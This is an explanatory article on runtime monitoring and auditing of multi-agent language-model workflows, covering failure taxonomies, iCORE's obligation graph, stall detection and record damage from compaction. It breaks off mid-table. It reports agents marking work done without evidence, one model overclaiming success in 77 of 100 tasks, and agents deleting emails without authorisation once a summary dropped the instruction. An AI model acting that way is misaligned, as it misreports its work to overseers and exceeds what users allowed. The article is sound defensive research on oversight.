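# Runtime monitoring and auditing of multi-agent language-model workflows

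## What goes wrong inside a multi-agent workflow, and what is a monitor for?

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act in steps. At each step, the model reads its instructions and the history so far, chooses an action such as searching the web or running code, receives the result, and continues. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by similar parts: a prompt that sets its initial state, a conversation that carries its current state, and tools for acting on its environment. A multi-agent workflow is a whole run in which several agents work on one assigned task and exchange messages and partial results. Developers build such workflows to split up a large task, run the parts in parallel, or have one model check another's work.

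Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent or sometimes an ordinary program that breaks up the task, hands the parts to other agents and decides when the run is over. In Magentic-One, a general-purpose system for web and file tasks, an orchestrator directs specialists such as a web-surfing agent. ChatDev imitates a software company, where agents in the roles of chief executive, programmer, reviewer and tester talk in pairs through fixed phases. *DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have no set roles and whose division of labour emerges from their messages.

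Every run leaves a transcript, the ordered log of messages, tool calls and outputs. The transcripts that Cemri and colleagues read by hand averaged over 15,000 lines. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines an artifact as any recorded output that a later step can refer to, consume or check, such as a plan, a code patch, a search result or a test report. It defines an obligation as a unit of work that the agents must deal with before the task is complete. Some obligations come with the original request, and others appear only as the agents organise themselves.

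### Three faults in an invented run

Suppose that a school wants a costed report on equipping a computer room. (The case is invented.) A script gives the job to three agents as four obligations of equal weight: find the prices, compute the total, write the code for a chart, and review the report. Some way into the run, the work state, meaning the record of what work remains, who holds it and what evidence supports its status, looks like this:

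| Obligation | Weight | Holder | Recorded status | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find prices | 0.25 | Search agent | In progress | The agent keeps sending the same query to a supplier's site, which returns a login page |
| Compute the total | 0.25 | Coding agent | Done | The record contains a figure, £18,400, but no price list and no calculation |
| Write the chart code | 0.25 | Search agent | Not started | The coding agent is free and writes better code |
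| Review the report | 0.25 | Review agent | Waiting | No fault: the review depends on the other three |

The price search is an example of stalled execution, in which work remains but the run makes no recorded progress on it. The search agent is still producing messages and tool calls at its usual rate, so a monitor that only counted activity would not detect the stall.

The total of £18,400 is an unjustified decision, meaning that the workflow treats a matter as settled although no valid evidence in the record supports it. The figure might be correct, by luck or because the model learned similar prices in training. The missing support is still a fault, because the review agent and the school will both rely on a sum that nobody can check.

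The chart code is a poor assignment, meaning that another available agent would do the work better than its current holder by more than a set margin. The margin is needed because a small improvement is not worth the effort of handing the work over.

In this run the faults also reinforce each other. The coding agent is free only because it marked the total as done without computing it, the review agent is waiting, and the only agent still working is stuck in a loop, so the whole workflow has stalled.

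The most developed scheme for auditing such runs is iCORE. Zhang and colleagues build it around the same three diagnoses, which they call stalled progress, unsupported work and beneficial reassignment. It covers only agents that cooperate and have no strategic aims of their own. An agent that deliberately conceals its errors is a different problem because it may also tamper with the evidence.

### Checking the output, the finished run, or the run in progress

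The simplest check looks only at the final output and compares it with a known answer or runs a test on it. This works when defects are visible in the output, but in multi-agent workflows they often are not. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for such systems, classed 75.17% of the failures it observed as silent, meaning the run ended without any error signal and returned a plausible-looking answer that manual inspection showed to be unusable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 25 runs of Magentic-One in which the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the experiment script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

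Even when the output is plainly wrong, it seldom shows why. Yang and colleagues list stalled agents, lost subproblems, duplicated work and premature termination as separate ways a run can fail, and note that they are hard to tell apart when only the final output is available.

Diagnosis after the run means reading the transcript to find which agent failed, and at which step. Developers need this to repair the next version of a system. It is hard for people as well as for the language models that often do the reading. The 25 runs just described come from an existing dataset with a label for the responsible agent. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, only 4 of those labels name the orchestrator, while the other 21 name a different agent, usually the web surfer, although the content filter had ended all 25 runs. Even an accurate diagnosis comes too late to save the run, because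 by then the agents have spent the money and may have sent the email or changed the file.

A monitor is a program or model that watches a run while it is under way, and only a monitor can change how that run ends. In the school's case, it could stop the search after the fifth identical query, keep the total from being marked as done until the coding agent attaches a calculation, and reassign the chart code to the better agent while that agent is still free. Timing matters most for the total, because once the chart and the review use the £18,400 figure, correcting it means redoing them too.

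How useful monitoring is depends on how often workflows recover from errors without help. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In these debates, several agents answer the same question over a number of rounds and see each other's answers between rounds. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. Recovery failures, in which agents had a correction or better evidence but did not use it, appeared in 94% of the failed debates and 37% of the successful ones. Premature consensus appeared in 71% and 20%, respectively.

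The gap in recovery is partly a matter of definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered. The equal rate of reasoning errors is more informative. It suggests that the chance to help lies largely between the first mistake and the final answer, which is where a monitor operates. But 91.2% of the successful debates contained at least one error, so a monitor that intervened at every error would have interrupted about nine in ten of them.

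Cemri and colleagues offer a small piece of direct evidence that checks during a run can help. They altered ChatDev so that a run ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews, or when the run reached a cap on the number of rounds. Successes on 32 programming tasks rose from 8 (25.0%) to 13 (40.6%). The altered system also had more rounds, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

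### How often the faults occur

Cemri and colleagues made that change while testing MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which many later studies have adopted. They began with 150 transcripts of programming and mathematics tasks from five multi-agent frameworks. Six experts, each spending more than 20 hours, read the transcripts without a prior list of faults and noted what went wrong until they found nothing new. Three annotators then labelled the transcripts five at a time, discussed and resolved their disagreements, and revised the definitions. After three rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

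A language model, OpenAI's o1, then did most of the labelling. Given the definitions and some worked examples, it agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77 and found 77% of the faults they had marked. The resulting dataset has 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, which ran mainly on models from the GPT-4 and Claude families.

MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. System design issues make up about 44% of failures, misalignment between agents about 32%, and weak verification of the task about 24%. The match below between these categories and the three faults is approximate.

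| Fault | Closest MAST modes | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled execution | Step repetition | 15.7% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% |
| Unjustified decision | Mismatch between reasoning and action | 13.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| | No or incomplete verification | 8.2% |
| Poor assignment | None; the nearest is disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |

The percentages for all 14 modes add up to 100, even though a single run can show several modes, so they must be shares of all the failure labels. The top line therefore means that 15.7% of the labels were for repeated steps, not that 15.7% of runs repeated steps.

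Cemri and colleagues illustrate the labels with examples. In one run, an agent correctly reported that a math problem lacked the information needed to solve it, but its partner answered every time with the same instruction to continue. In another, the agent responsible for running a test said its output was "just an example", and the planning agent thanked it for running the test and proceeded as if the test had passed.

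Not every label marks a problem that makes a run fail. In ChatDev, step repetition occurred in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones, while unawareness of termination conditions occurred in 10% of failed runs and no successful ones. These round figures probably come from a small sample, but *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for repetition in 310 transcripts of an agent that used newer models to diagnose outages in computer systems. Over 90% of the successful runs with the model Kimi-K2 contained repeated steps, because restoring a service involves checking the same metric several times. Incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure in that data, though the article lists it as fatal in one place and as recoverable in another.

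Other work from 2026 also suggests that the mix of failures has changed since MAST. *CLI-Universe* (2026) labelled each failed run on a set of command-line tasks with the one failure mode most responsible. Step repetition accounted for 0–7% of failures among frontier models and 23% for a much smaller 32-billion-parameter model. The frontier models failed mostly because verification was weak, absent or incorrect. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of 100 research tasks. Stronger models seem to repeat steps less often but still claim success without enough evidence. However, the agents in the outage and command-line studies worked alone, and percentages based on one main cause per failure are not comparable with shares of all labels.

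There is less recent evidence on agents working together. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to a workflow in which one model carries out a task and can consult a stronger one. The dominant errors in its failed runs were incorrect verification and ignoring the other agent's input. The latter made up only 1.9% of the labels in the original MAST data, so frequencies evidently depend on how a workflow is built. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports MAST percentages for its own runs, but they match the original ones almost to the last decimal, so it would be unwise to treat them as independent confirmation. *MASIF* (2026) used a recent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to annotate 1,828 multi-agent transcripts, 1,048 of them from the MAST dataset. Two people audited 45 of the transcripts and found 21 further faults that the model had missed, which suggests that counts made this way tend to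 be too low.

None of these studies repeats the MAST count on the same frameworks with current models. The kinds of fault have clearly persisted, but the percentages are best read as describing systems built on older models.

Poor assignment is the least well measured of the three faults. The closest figure comes from *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026), which studied four systems that each used GPT-4o as orchestrator. Its annotators attributed an average of 67.7% of failures to the orchestrator and the rest to the agents under it. That figure combines bad plans with bad routing, and only bad routing sends work to the wrong agent. It may also overstate the orchestrator's share, because an orchestrator fails more often when it has to make up for other agents' errors. A more basic problem is that a transcript shows only how the assigned agent did, so nobody can label an assignment as poor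 without separate evidence of what each agent is good at.

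## What must be recorded before a monitor can check the work?

A monitor can check only what the workflow records, and each fault in the school's run requires different information to detect. Detecting the stalled price search requires the history of actions and a list of unfinished work. The unsupported total requires a record of the evidence the coding agent produced, and the poor assignment of the chart code requires evidence of how well each agent writes code. Ordinary records contain some of this information but rarely all of it.

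### Four views of the same run

The transcript of the school's run would contain the repeated queries and the message giving £18,400. A reader would still have to work out that producing the total was a separate task, that this message marked it as done, and that no calculation came before it. *LEDGER* (2026), a tool for reviewing recorded agent sessions, is motivated by the same problem, that reviewers of a flat record must rebuild the structure of the task and its links to evidence by hand. Logs also have gaps. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study that replayed existing agent logs through a rule-checking monitor. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the monitor could not properly check rules that depend on earlier events.

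A graph of interactions adds the links between events. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) builds one by extending W3C PROV, a web standard that describes where data came from using relations such as "used" and "was generated by". The Dynamic Interaction Graph of Yang and colleagues links agents' activations to the events between them, and needs no labels for what the work is about. A graph of the school's run would show that the coding agent produced its figure without reading a price list, but not which work remains. PROV also does not directly express that an item supports or contradicts a claim, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, because that depends on comparing the item's content with the claim.

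A task list has the opposite strengths. It would show that the review is waiting and that the search agent holds two of the four obligations. It would also hint at a problem with the total, which is marked as done while the prices it depends on are still missing. But if the search agent had delivered a price list and the coding agent had never opened it, the task list would show no problem, even though the £18,400 total would still be a guess.

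Zhang and colleagues therefore link the agents' interactions to the work. Their representation, iCORE (Integrated Cooperation-Obligation Representation), describes a workflow at any moment by a state X = (G, Q, Π).

### The three parts of an iCORE state

The nodes of the cooperation graph G are actions, such as a web query, and artifacts, such as the page it returned. Its edges show which actions produced, used, passed on or checked which artifacts. Every edge runs from an earlier node to a later one, so the graph has no cycles. Each repeated action gets its own node, so five identical queries appear as five actions rather than as one link between an agent and a website. Nodes can also carry details such as the acting agent and the tool.

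Q is the obligation graph. Its nodes are obligations, and its edges record relations between them, for example that one depends on another, refines it or contradicts it. Each obligation has an assignee, or a mark that it has none, and one of eight statuses. Work is unresolved while it is:

- open: identified, but not yet possible to start;
- ready: possible to start;
- blocked: waiting on a recorded condition;
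- submitted: awaiting validation or combination with other results.

Work is settled once it is:

- closed: execution is complete;
- accepted: validated, so it can count towards the task;
- rejected: it failed validation;
- invalid: unusable under the validation rules.

Work can therefore be settled without having succeeded. An agent also cannot remove required work from the graph without valid evidence that the work is excluded, duplicated, irrelevant or superseded.

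The audit map, Π, connects the two graphs and has three parts. The first, π, links each action or artifact to the obligations it affects. The second, ω, records the operation an action performed on each of those obligations, such as assigning, verifying or resolving it. The same action can perform different operations on different obligations. The third, κ, stores certificates, which are pieces of evidence with an identifier, a claim, the premises behind the claim, and an issuer. A separate procedure, the validator, determines whether a certificate is acceptable.

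For example, suppose that in the school's run the search agent has sent five identical queries, and that the designers tested each agent's coding beforehand and entered the results in G.

| Obligation | Status and assignee in Q | Relevant nodes in G | Links and certificates in Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find prices | Ready; search agent | Five queries and five login pages | All ten nodes link to this obligation; no certificate for a price |
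| Compute the total | Closed; coding agent | The action of reporting a total, and the message with £18,400 | The action links here as "resolve"; no certificate |
| Write the chart code | Ready; search agent | The script's assignment and the coding test results | The assignment links here as "assign"; the test results favour the coding agent |
| Review the report | Blocked; review agent | The script's assignment | A certificate records that the review must wait for the other three |

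The fault in the total is now visible because Q contains a closed obligation, but nothing in Π justifies closing it. The table shows the run as a passive observer would record it. A system that enforced iCORE's rules would keep the message in G but would not mark the total as closed. Q could then show the attempt only as failed or pending, for example as rejected or awaiting repair.

Under iCORE's rules, private prompts and a model's hidden chain of thought cannot support a claim unless their effect appears as an observable action, artifact or certificate premise. Even if the coding agent added up real prices correctly in its hidden reasoning, the total would count as unsupported. This makes the audit stricter than a judgement about whether the agent reasoned well. It also means the monitor doesn't have to rely on a model's account of itself, which Shah and Kathrotia warn may misreport what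 the model read or why it acted. In the school's case, the agent can easily fix the problem by running the sum in a tool and attaching the output.

### What the designers must specify beforehand

A monitor cannot check the work until someone has defined what counts as an action, an obligation and adequate evidence. In iCORE, the application's designers fix these definitions before the run in a five-part declaration package, D.

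| Part of D | What it specifies | The school's case |
|---|---|---|
| Observable types | Which actions and artifacts the system records, and which of their fields matter | Queries, web pages, price lists, calculations, code files |
| Agents | The finite set of agents that can take part | The search, coding and review agents |
| Operations | What an action can do to an obligation | Create, assign, reassign, transform, verify, resolve |
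| Validation rules | What evidence each kind of claim needs | A total needs a price list and a calculation that gives the same figure |
| Interfaces | How to value each agent for each obligation, how to weight obligations, what an update may read, which differences between states are immaterial, and when the run is over | Coding test scores; a weight of 0.25 for each obligation |

The designers must foresee the kinds of work and the kinds of evidence, but they do not have to list every obligation in advance, because new ones can appear as the agents organise themselves.

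That is feasible where a field already has settled standards of evidence. *StructureClaw* (2026), a system for structural engineering, keeps reports separate from analysis results, so a report cannot serve as evidence that an analysis was run. The record must contain an analysis result or a supported check for each numerical claim. The same rule would have flagged the school's total.

Open-ended work is harder to check. If the school had asked for a persuasive case to put to its governors, the designers could still require a source for every price, but they could not write a reliable test for persuasiveness. Zhang and colleagues accept that when the validation rules do not fully capture the quality of the work, iCORE can expose unsupported steps but cannot certify the rest. An agent's value is also hard to measure, because it may have to combine the chance of success with speed, cost and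 risk. If no single number is defensible, they advise reporting the criteria separately and giving up iCORE's numerical guarantee about assignments.

Their trials provide little evidence of how much labour the declarations require. The tasks were small and exact, such as finding four numbers that must sum to 10. The language model chose from a list of ready-made actions whose fields already included task values and evidence templates. Nobody had to decide whether a paragraph of free text had resolved an obligation, which would be a frequent source of error in a real workflow. The published measurements cover items such as running time and model calls, but not the designers' time.

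A simpler option is to keep the workflow's record as it is and require a set format for the auditor's report. *EAIR* (2026), a study of interaction risks in company workflows, tested this on 100 recorded runs. When the auditing model had to follow a full audit procedure with a required report format, 80 of its 81 findings cited workflow steps that a program could locate. With a simple free-text prompt, 42 of the same model's 87 findings did. The program checks only that the cited step exists, not that it supports the finding. A report format also cannot supply evidence that the workflow never recorded. Still, the result suggests that some of the benefit of structure does not require a full obligation graph.

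### The projection-insufficiency theorem

Zhang and colleagues also argue formally for joining the views. A projection is a view that keeps part of a state and discards the rest. Theirs keeps only which nodes in G connect to which. In this theorem, a monitor is "sound" if it never declares that a property holds when it does not, and "complete" if it always declares that the property holds when it does.

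The theorem applies to any collection of states that includes two with the same bare shape, only one of which is work-sound (valid evidence backs every claim that matters). It states that no monitor restricted to the bare shape can be both sound and complete about work soundness on that collection. The same holds for assignment stability.

To prove this, let X⁺ be the work-sound state and X⁻ the other one, and let ρ(X) be what the monitor observes of a state X. The monitor's verdict depends only on ρ(X), and ρ(X⁺) = ρ(X⁻), so it must give both states the same verdict. That verdict is wrong about X⁻ if it is "work-sound" and wrong about X⁺ otherwise. A randomized monitor cannot be error-free either, because it must declare both states work-sound with the same probability, and that probability would have to be 1 for X⁺ and 0 for X⁻.

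Without labels, the record of the school's run would look the same whether the coding agent read a price list and produced a sum or read a login page and produced a guess. In both cases, it would show an artifact leading to an action leading to another artifact.

The theorem is narrow. It concerns monitors that receive only the bare shape of the graph, without who acted, when, with what tool or on what content, and few people would build such a monitor. It does not apply to the graphs in *PROV-AGENT* and the work of Yang and colleagues, which keep many of these labels. It also assumes that the troublesome pair of states exists, and it rules out only perfect monitors. In iCORE's own trials, a monitor given only the interactions still detected many of the unsupported claims.

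The proof's reasoning is more useful than the theorem because it applies to any view. A designer can test a proposed record by looking for two runs that appear identical in it although only one is sound. Such pairs are easy to find for a task list, as the unopened price list showed. Whether they exist for a transcript depends on what each entry contains. Zhang and colleagues prove separately that an ordered record of every legal update, with its effects on G, Q and Π, is enough to reconstruct every state apart from details declared immaterial. A log can therefore be sufficient if each entry also gives the obligation that changed and the evidence for the change, though ordinary logs rarely include either.

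### How the record gets damaged during a run

Even a complete record helps only while it stays intact, and long runs put it at risk. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the history outgrows this window, the agent system usually replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that the model no longer receives anything the summary left out.

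If the summary that agents work from omits an obligation, a monitor can detect the omission only if it has a separate record of the obligations. Even then, the agents may already be acting on incomplete instructions.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent instructed to suggest emails for deletion but delete nothing until told to. The agent made no unauthorised deletions before compaction in any of 100 sessions, but it made them after compaction in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. In a broader test, the researchers inserted constraints into long histories, and the compaction methods kept 17% of the constraints on average. When a separate program extracted the constraints and appended them to the summary,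 over 90% were kept.

Those tests relied mainly on smaller or open-weight models. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on long research and programming tasks. For these two models, compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to task scores. But the programming tasks came with three rules against cheating, and the first summary omitted about one of them on average. By the tenth summary, about two were missing. According to the researchers, scores held up because an agent can reread its files to recover its progress, while rules were lost because they exist only in the conversation. A good final score is therefore weak evidence that the instructions survived, although the count of missing rules covers only two programming tasks.

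Consolidation, in which a system merges stored memories across runs, can separate a claim from its source. For example, a note that an old forum post priced computers at £450 each might become a plain statement that they cost £450 each. In iCORE's terms, the claim has lost its certificate. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this kind of loss, called authority collapse, in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the unauthorised actions that resulted.

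Restoring a checkpoint causes damage when only part of the system returns to the earlier point. The files may be restored while the conversation history, stored memories or the model server's cache still contain the abandoned attempt. The cache holds intermediate computations on text the model has already processed. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, leftover cache changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in sessions where the server keeps its cache after an aborted step.

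State-transfer auditing is a proposed method that logs every movement of information between the model's context, the session history, long-term memory and the outside environment. It covers eight kinds of transfer, including compaction, consolidation, rollback, tool results entering the context and one agent delegating work to another. The program code around the model writes each entry to a store that the agents cannot alter. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so later tampering can be detected.

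| Transfer | What can go wrong | What to log | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The summary omits a constraint or an identifier | What the summary kept and dropped, with a pointer to the full transcript | Text matching for identifiers; a model for constraints that the summary rewords |
| Consolidation | A claim loses its source, or remains after the facts change | Source entries, authority labels and revoked entries | Ordinary code for sources and revocations; a model for authority labels |
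| Rollback | Some stores return to the checkpoint and others do not | Matching identifiers for files, transcript, memory and cache; actions already carried out | Comparison of identifiers |

Shah and Kathrotia tested a Python version on 240 runs, 120 of them clean and 20 with each of six kinds of planted fault. With the full records, the system detected 98.3% of the faulty runs and raised no false alarms. Checks in ordinary code alone detected 91.7%, missing only constraints that were lost in rewording. Monitoring from a log of tool calls detected 16.7%. Monitoring from records in OpenTelemetry, a common tracing format, detected 23.3% and raised false alarms on 35.0% of the clean runs. The links between each piece of information and its sources mattered most for locating a fault. Without them, the share of faulty runs in which the system found the exact step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. The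 code-based part of the logging added a median delay of less than a tenth of a millisecond per transfer and used about half a kilobyte per entry.

These scores probably overstate how well the method works. The planted faults closely match the fields that the new records contain and the rival logs lack, so the test shows that the fields are useful for such faults, not how often the faults occur. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that live model workloads need broader evaluation, and that nobody has measured the cost or the detection rate of the model-based constraint check on real failures. The fingerprints protect entries against later changes, but not against errors the program made when writing them. iCORE's trials did not cover this kind of damage either. They injected missing evidence, poor assignments, delayed verification and stalls, but no faulty compaction, consolidation or rollback.

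## How can a monitor tell that work has stalled?

In the school's run, the review agent and the search agent have both gone several steps without finishing anything, but only the search agent is stuck. A monitor that checked only for finished work could not tell them apart, and one that checked only for activity would wrongly flag the review agent.

### Five situations that look alike

| Situation | Example from the school's run | What identifies it in the record |
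|---|---|---|
| Legitimate waiting | The review agent waits for the other obligations | The wait has a recorded condition that other work can still meet |
| Repetition | The search agent sends the same query five times | The action and its result repeat, and no obligation changes |
| Deadlock | The coding agent waits for a price list, while the search agent waits for the coding agent to specify its format | Each agent waits for the other |
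| Activity without progress | The search agent rewords its query each time but always reaches the login page | The actions differ, but no obligation gains evidence or changes status |
| Stopping too early | The script sends off the report before anyone has found the prices | A final answer exists while required work remains |

Repeating an action is sometimes correct. The outage-diagnosis agents, for example, had to check the same metric several times. A monitor therefore has to look at the effect of a repeated action as well as the action itself.

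A monitor needs the same list of unfinished work to detect the opposite problem, a run that stops too early. Under iCORE, a run counts as successfully finished only when no required work is unresolved, accepted work covers every required part of the task, and no action still under way could change the result.

### Why inactivity alone proves nothing

Suppose a run has made no progress for n steps. In one continuation, the supplier's site starts working at step n + 1 and the search succeeds. In another, the site never works again. The record up to step n is the same in both cases, so no monitor can tell them apart at that point, as in the proof of the projection-insufficiency theorem. This holds for every n, so no period of inactivity, however long, can prove that the run will never make progress.

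A monitor can prove that work has stalled from a record of which agents are waiting for which, regardless of how long they have waited. If a coding agent and a search agent are waiting for each other, and the workflow's rules allow nothing else to release either one, neither will move without outside help.

In most other cases, a monitor needs a progress test and a patience threshold. The test defines which changes count as progress, and the threshold is the number of steps without progress after which the monitor intervenes. Reaching the threshold is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the work has stalled permanently.

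### What should count as progress

The loosest tests measure activity. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, part of a small open-source tool for running coding agents, counts an agent as making progress if its log file grows or has a new modification time. This detects an agent that has crashed or frozen, but it would not detect the school's stalled search, because every failed query makes the log longer.

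A structured list of work gives the monitor more to check. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026) describes a mathematical research system whose task ledger gives each item an identifier, a description, an owner and a status. Automated checks ensure that every pending item has an owner and that the system can trace every blockage. This is meant to stop agents from claiming progress in vague prose. But an agent could still mark unfinished work as done unless the system requires evidence for the change.

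A strict test of progress would count only obligations that a validator has accepted. This can miss useful work, such as splitting a large obligation into four smaller ones, which adds to the list of unfinished work, or finding an error, which may reopen an obligation already accepted.

A test that counts every change in the work state as progress can miss a stall, because two agents could hand the chart code back and forth forever, and each handover would change the recorded assignee. iCORE's general definition of a "productive" update covers any change that the designers have not declared immaterial, so it includes these handovers unless the designers have declared changes of assignee immaterial. The patience counter uses a separate progress test, which the designers write before the run and can make stricter. For example, they could count each obligation once when an agent submits it and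 once when the validator accepts it, and not count handovers at all.

### How iCORE's counter works

Zhang and colleagues use a counter h, which starts at zero, and a patience threshold H, which the designers fix before the run.

| Event | Effect on h |
|---|---|
| The system commits an ordinary step that passes the progress test | Resets to 0 |
| The system commits a legal step that does not pass the test | Rises by 1 |
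| The audit rejects a proposed step | Rises by 1 |
| No productive step is available | Rises by 1 |
| The system commits a repair that passes the progress test | Resets to 0 |
| The system commits a repair that does not pass the test | Rises by 1 |
| The audit rejects a repair | Rises by 1 |

If H is 3 and the search agent's queries are the only steps, the third failed query triggers an intervention. A repair that only rewrites the plan still adds one to the counter, so an agent cannot avoid scrutiny by responding without advancing the work.

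Zhang and colleagues describe h as a count of consecutive iterations, but their pseudocode can raise it twice in one iteration, once for a failed ordinary step and once for a failed repair. It also keeps h at or above H after an unsuccessful repair, so the monitor intervenes in every later iteration until something passes the progress test or the run ends. H therefore controls the delay before the first intervention, but not the gap between later ones.

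The whole run also has only one counter, h. If the progress test accepts progress on any obligation, steady work on the chart would keep resetting h while the price search remained stuck. A separate counter for each obligation would expose that stall, but it would need to allow for obligations that are properly waiting their turn.

Two other conditions in iCORE are easy to confuse with reaching the threshold:

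- **No productive step available** describes the present. It means that no ordinary update is currently possible that would change the work state in a way that matters. The monitor intervenes at once, whatever the value of h. By contrast, a run can reach the threshold while useful steps remain open, such as trying a different supplier.
- **Certified stuck** requires valid evidence that something outside the workflow prevents it from continuing. The school's run might need a password that only the bursar holds. The procedure checks for such evidence only after rejecting a repair, and if it finds any, it ends the run with a report of "stuck". The report describes the state of the run and does not certify that the task is impossible.

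### Choosing the patience threshold

Suppose that each step of a healthy run is independently a harmless wait with probability 0.30 and otherwise makes progress. (Zhang and colleagues inject stalls with the same probability in their trials.) A given stretch of H steps then consists entirely of waits with probability 0.30 to the power H. A run contains many such stretches, so the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher.

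| Threshold H | Probability that a given stretch is all waits | Chance of a false alarm within 20 steps | Average steps until the first false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 77% | 14 |
| 3 | 0.027 | 31% | 51 |
| 4 | 0.0081 | 10% | 175 |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 3% | 586 |

A higher threshold H wastes more steps when a workflow has really stalled, because the monitor acts only after H steps. The best threshold depends on how this loss compares with the number of steps a false alarm wastes. Suppose one run in five really stalls, healthy runs last 20 steps, and each healthy run has at most one false alarm. If a false alarm wastes five steps, a threshold of 5 gives the lowest average loss, about 1.1 steps per run, compared with 3.5 for a threshold of 2. If a false alarm wastes only one step, the best threshold is 3.

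These figures are optimistic because they assume that steps are independent. A slow website tends to delay several steps in a row. If each waiting step has a 0.80 probability of being followed by another, a wait that has just begun will last at least four steps about half the time (0.80³ ≈ 0.51). If steps were independent, this would happen less than 3% of the time. Designers would do better to measure how long harmless waits last in their own workflow and set the threshold above the usual length.

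Waiting for a slow validator can look like a stall. Suppose the coding agent submits a correct total in step 10 and the certificate arrives in step 12. If only acceptance counts as progress, steps 10 and 11 both raise the counter, so a threshold of 2 triggers an intervention just before the certificate arrives. A threshold of 3 avoids that intervention, but if the other agents have nothing to do, the rule about productive steps still triggers one in step 11.

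iCORE's "submitted" status marks such a wait, but the published procedure has no rule that pauses the counter or holds back an intervention while it lasts. Designers could add one with a deadline. Without the deadline, the workflow would wait forever for a validator that had crashed.

### The Dynamic Interaction Graph

iCORE's progress test relies on labels for the work. Yang and colleagues designed the Dynamic Interaction Graph (DIG) to detect stalls and related faults from the pattern of interactions alone.

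In DIG, an event is something agents can send one another, such as a problem, a partial result or a message. Each agent keeps incoming events in a buffer. The graph has an activation node for each period in which an agent is active, which records when the period started and ended. It also has a node for each event, which records when the event was created and each time it was delivered. Edges link each activation to the events it generates, and each event to the activations it triggers.

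An active agent can perform five operations:

- respond: act on the events in its buffer and produce new ones;
- wait: leave the events in the buffer;
- reroute: forward selected events to other agents;
- discard: drop selected events;
- submit: respond with the final answer, which ends the run.

The graph marks waiting and discarding as non-productive. When an agent reroutes an event, the original delivery is non-productive and the redirected one is productive. DIG classifies an activation as generating problems if it produces more events than it receives, and as reducing them otherwise. This measure is crude because an agent that sends two messages about one finished result would seem to have created more work.

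Whenever an agent generates an event, the system holds it back and searches the graph for seven patterns. It can then add information to the event, with or without sending it elsewhere, or create a new event.

| Pattern | How DIG detects it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Early termination | An agent submits an answer while an unresolved event has no path to it | Return the answer to that agent with a note of the unresolved events |
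| Missing termination | Agents have consumed all the work, but no answer appears within a time limit | Add a note that no work remains |
| Orphaned event | An event has no recipient for too long | Return it to its creator with its status |
| Deadlock | Work remains, but no agent becomes active within a time limit | Send a new event to all agents |
| Excessive rerouting | Agents keep forwarding an event without acting on it | Add a note about the repeated forwarding |
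| Cross-lineage aggregation | One agent receives events that come from different branches of the work | Add each event's ancestry |
| Repeated subproblem solving | Several activations work on the same earlier event | Add a note about which part may be repeated |

A check that runs only when a new event appears cannot detect a complete deadlock, because no new events appear. DIG's logical clock also stops then, because it advances only when agents interact. The monitor therefore needs an ordinary timer, but Yang and colleagues describe DIG's time limits only as "reasonable".

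DIG would probably also miss the school's stalled search. If the agent responds to each login page with a new query, every event has a recipient that acts on it, and the graph shows a chain of productive steps. Yang and colleagues prove that the graph is sufficient for any diagnosis that depends only on the interactions it records, but this follows almost directly from how they define such a diagnosis and does not help with stalls visible only in the content. They present DIG as a layer to combine with detectors that examine meaning.

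### What DIG achieved on its two test tasks

Yang and colleagues tested the repairs on two artificial tasks. Each agent had a numerical capacity and each piece of work had a numerical load. Agents could split, process or merge pieces. They could process the pieces in any order in Count Frequency, but had to finish each stage before starting the next in Research Job. The error score was the share of the work missing from the answer plus any excess from duplicated work, so a perfect answer scored 0.

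The table compares ten runs with DIG's repairs and ten without them in each setting. The p-value is for the reduction in error, and values below 0.05 are conventionally considered significant. "Mixed" teams had agents of different capacities.

| Task and team | Load | Error without DIG | Error with DIG | Change in mean running time | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count Frequency, 4 equal | 4,000 | 0.083 | 0.025 | −18% | 0.124 |
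| Count Frequency, 4 equal | 8,000 | 0.688 | 0.588 | +41% | 0.037 |
| Count Frequency, 6 equal | 6,000 | 0.100 | 0.017 | +13% | 0.271 |
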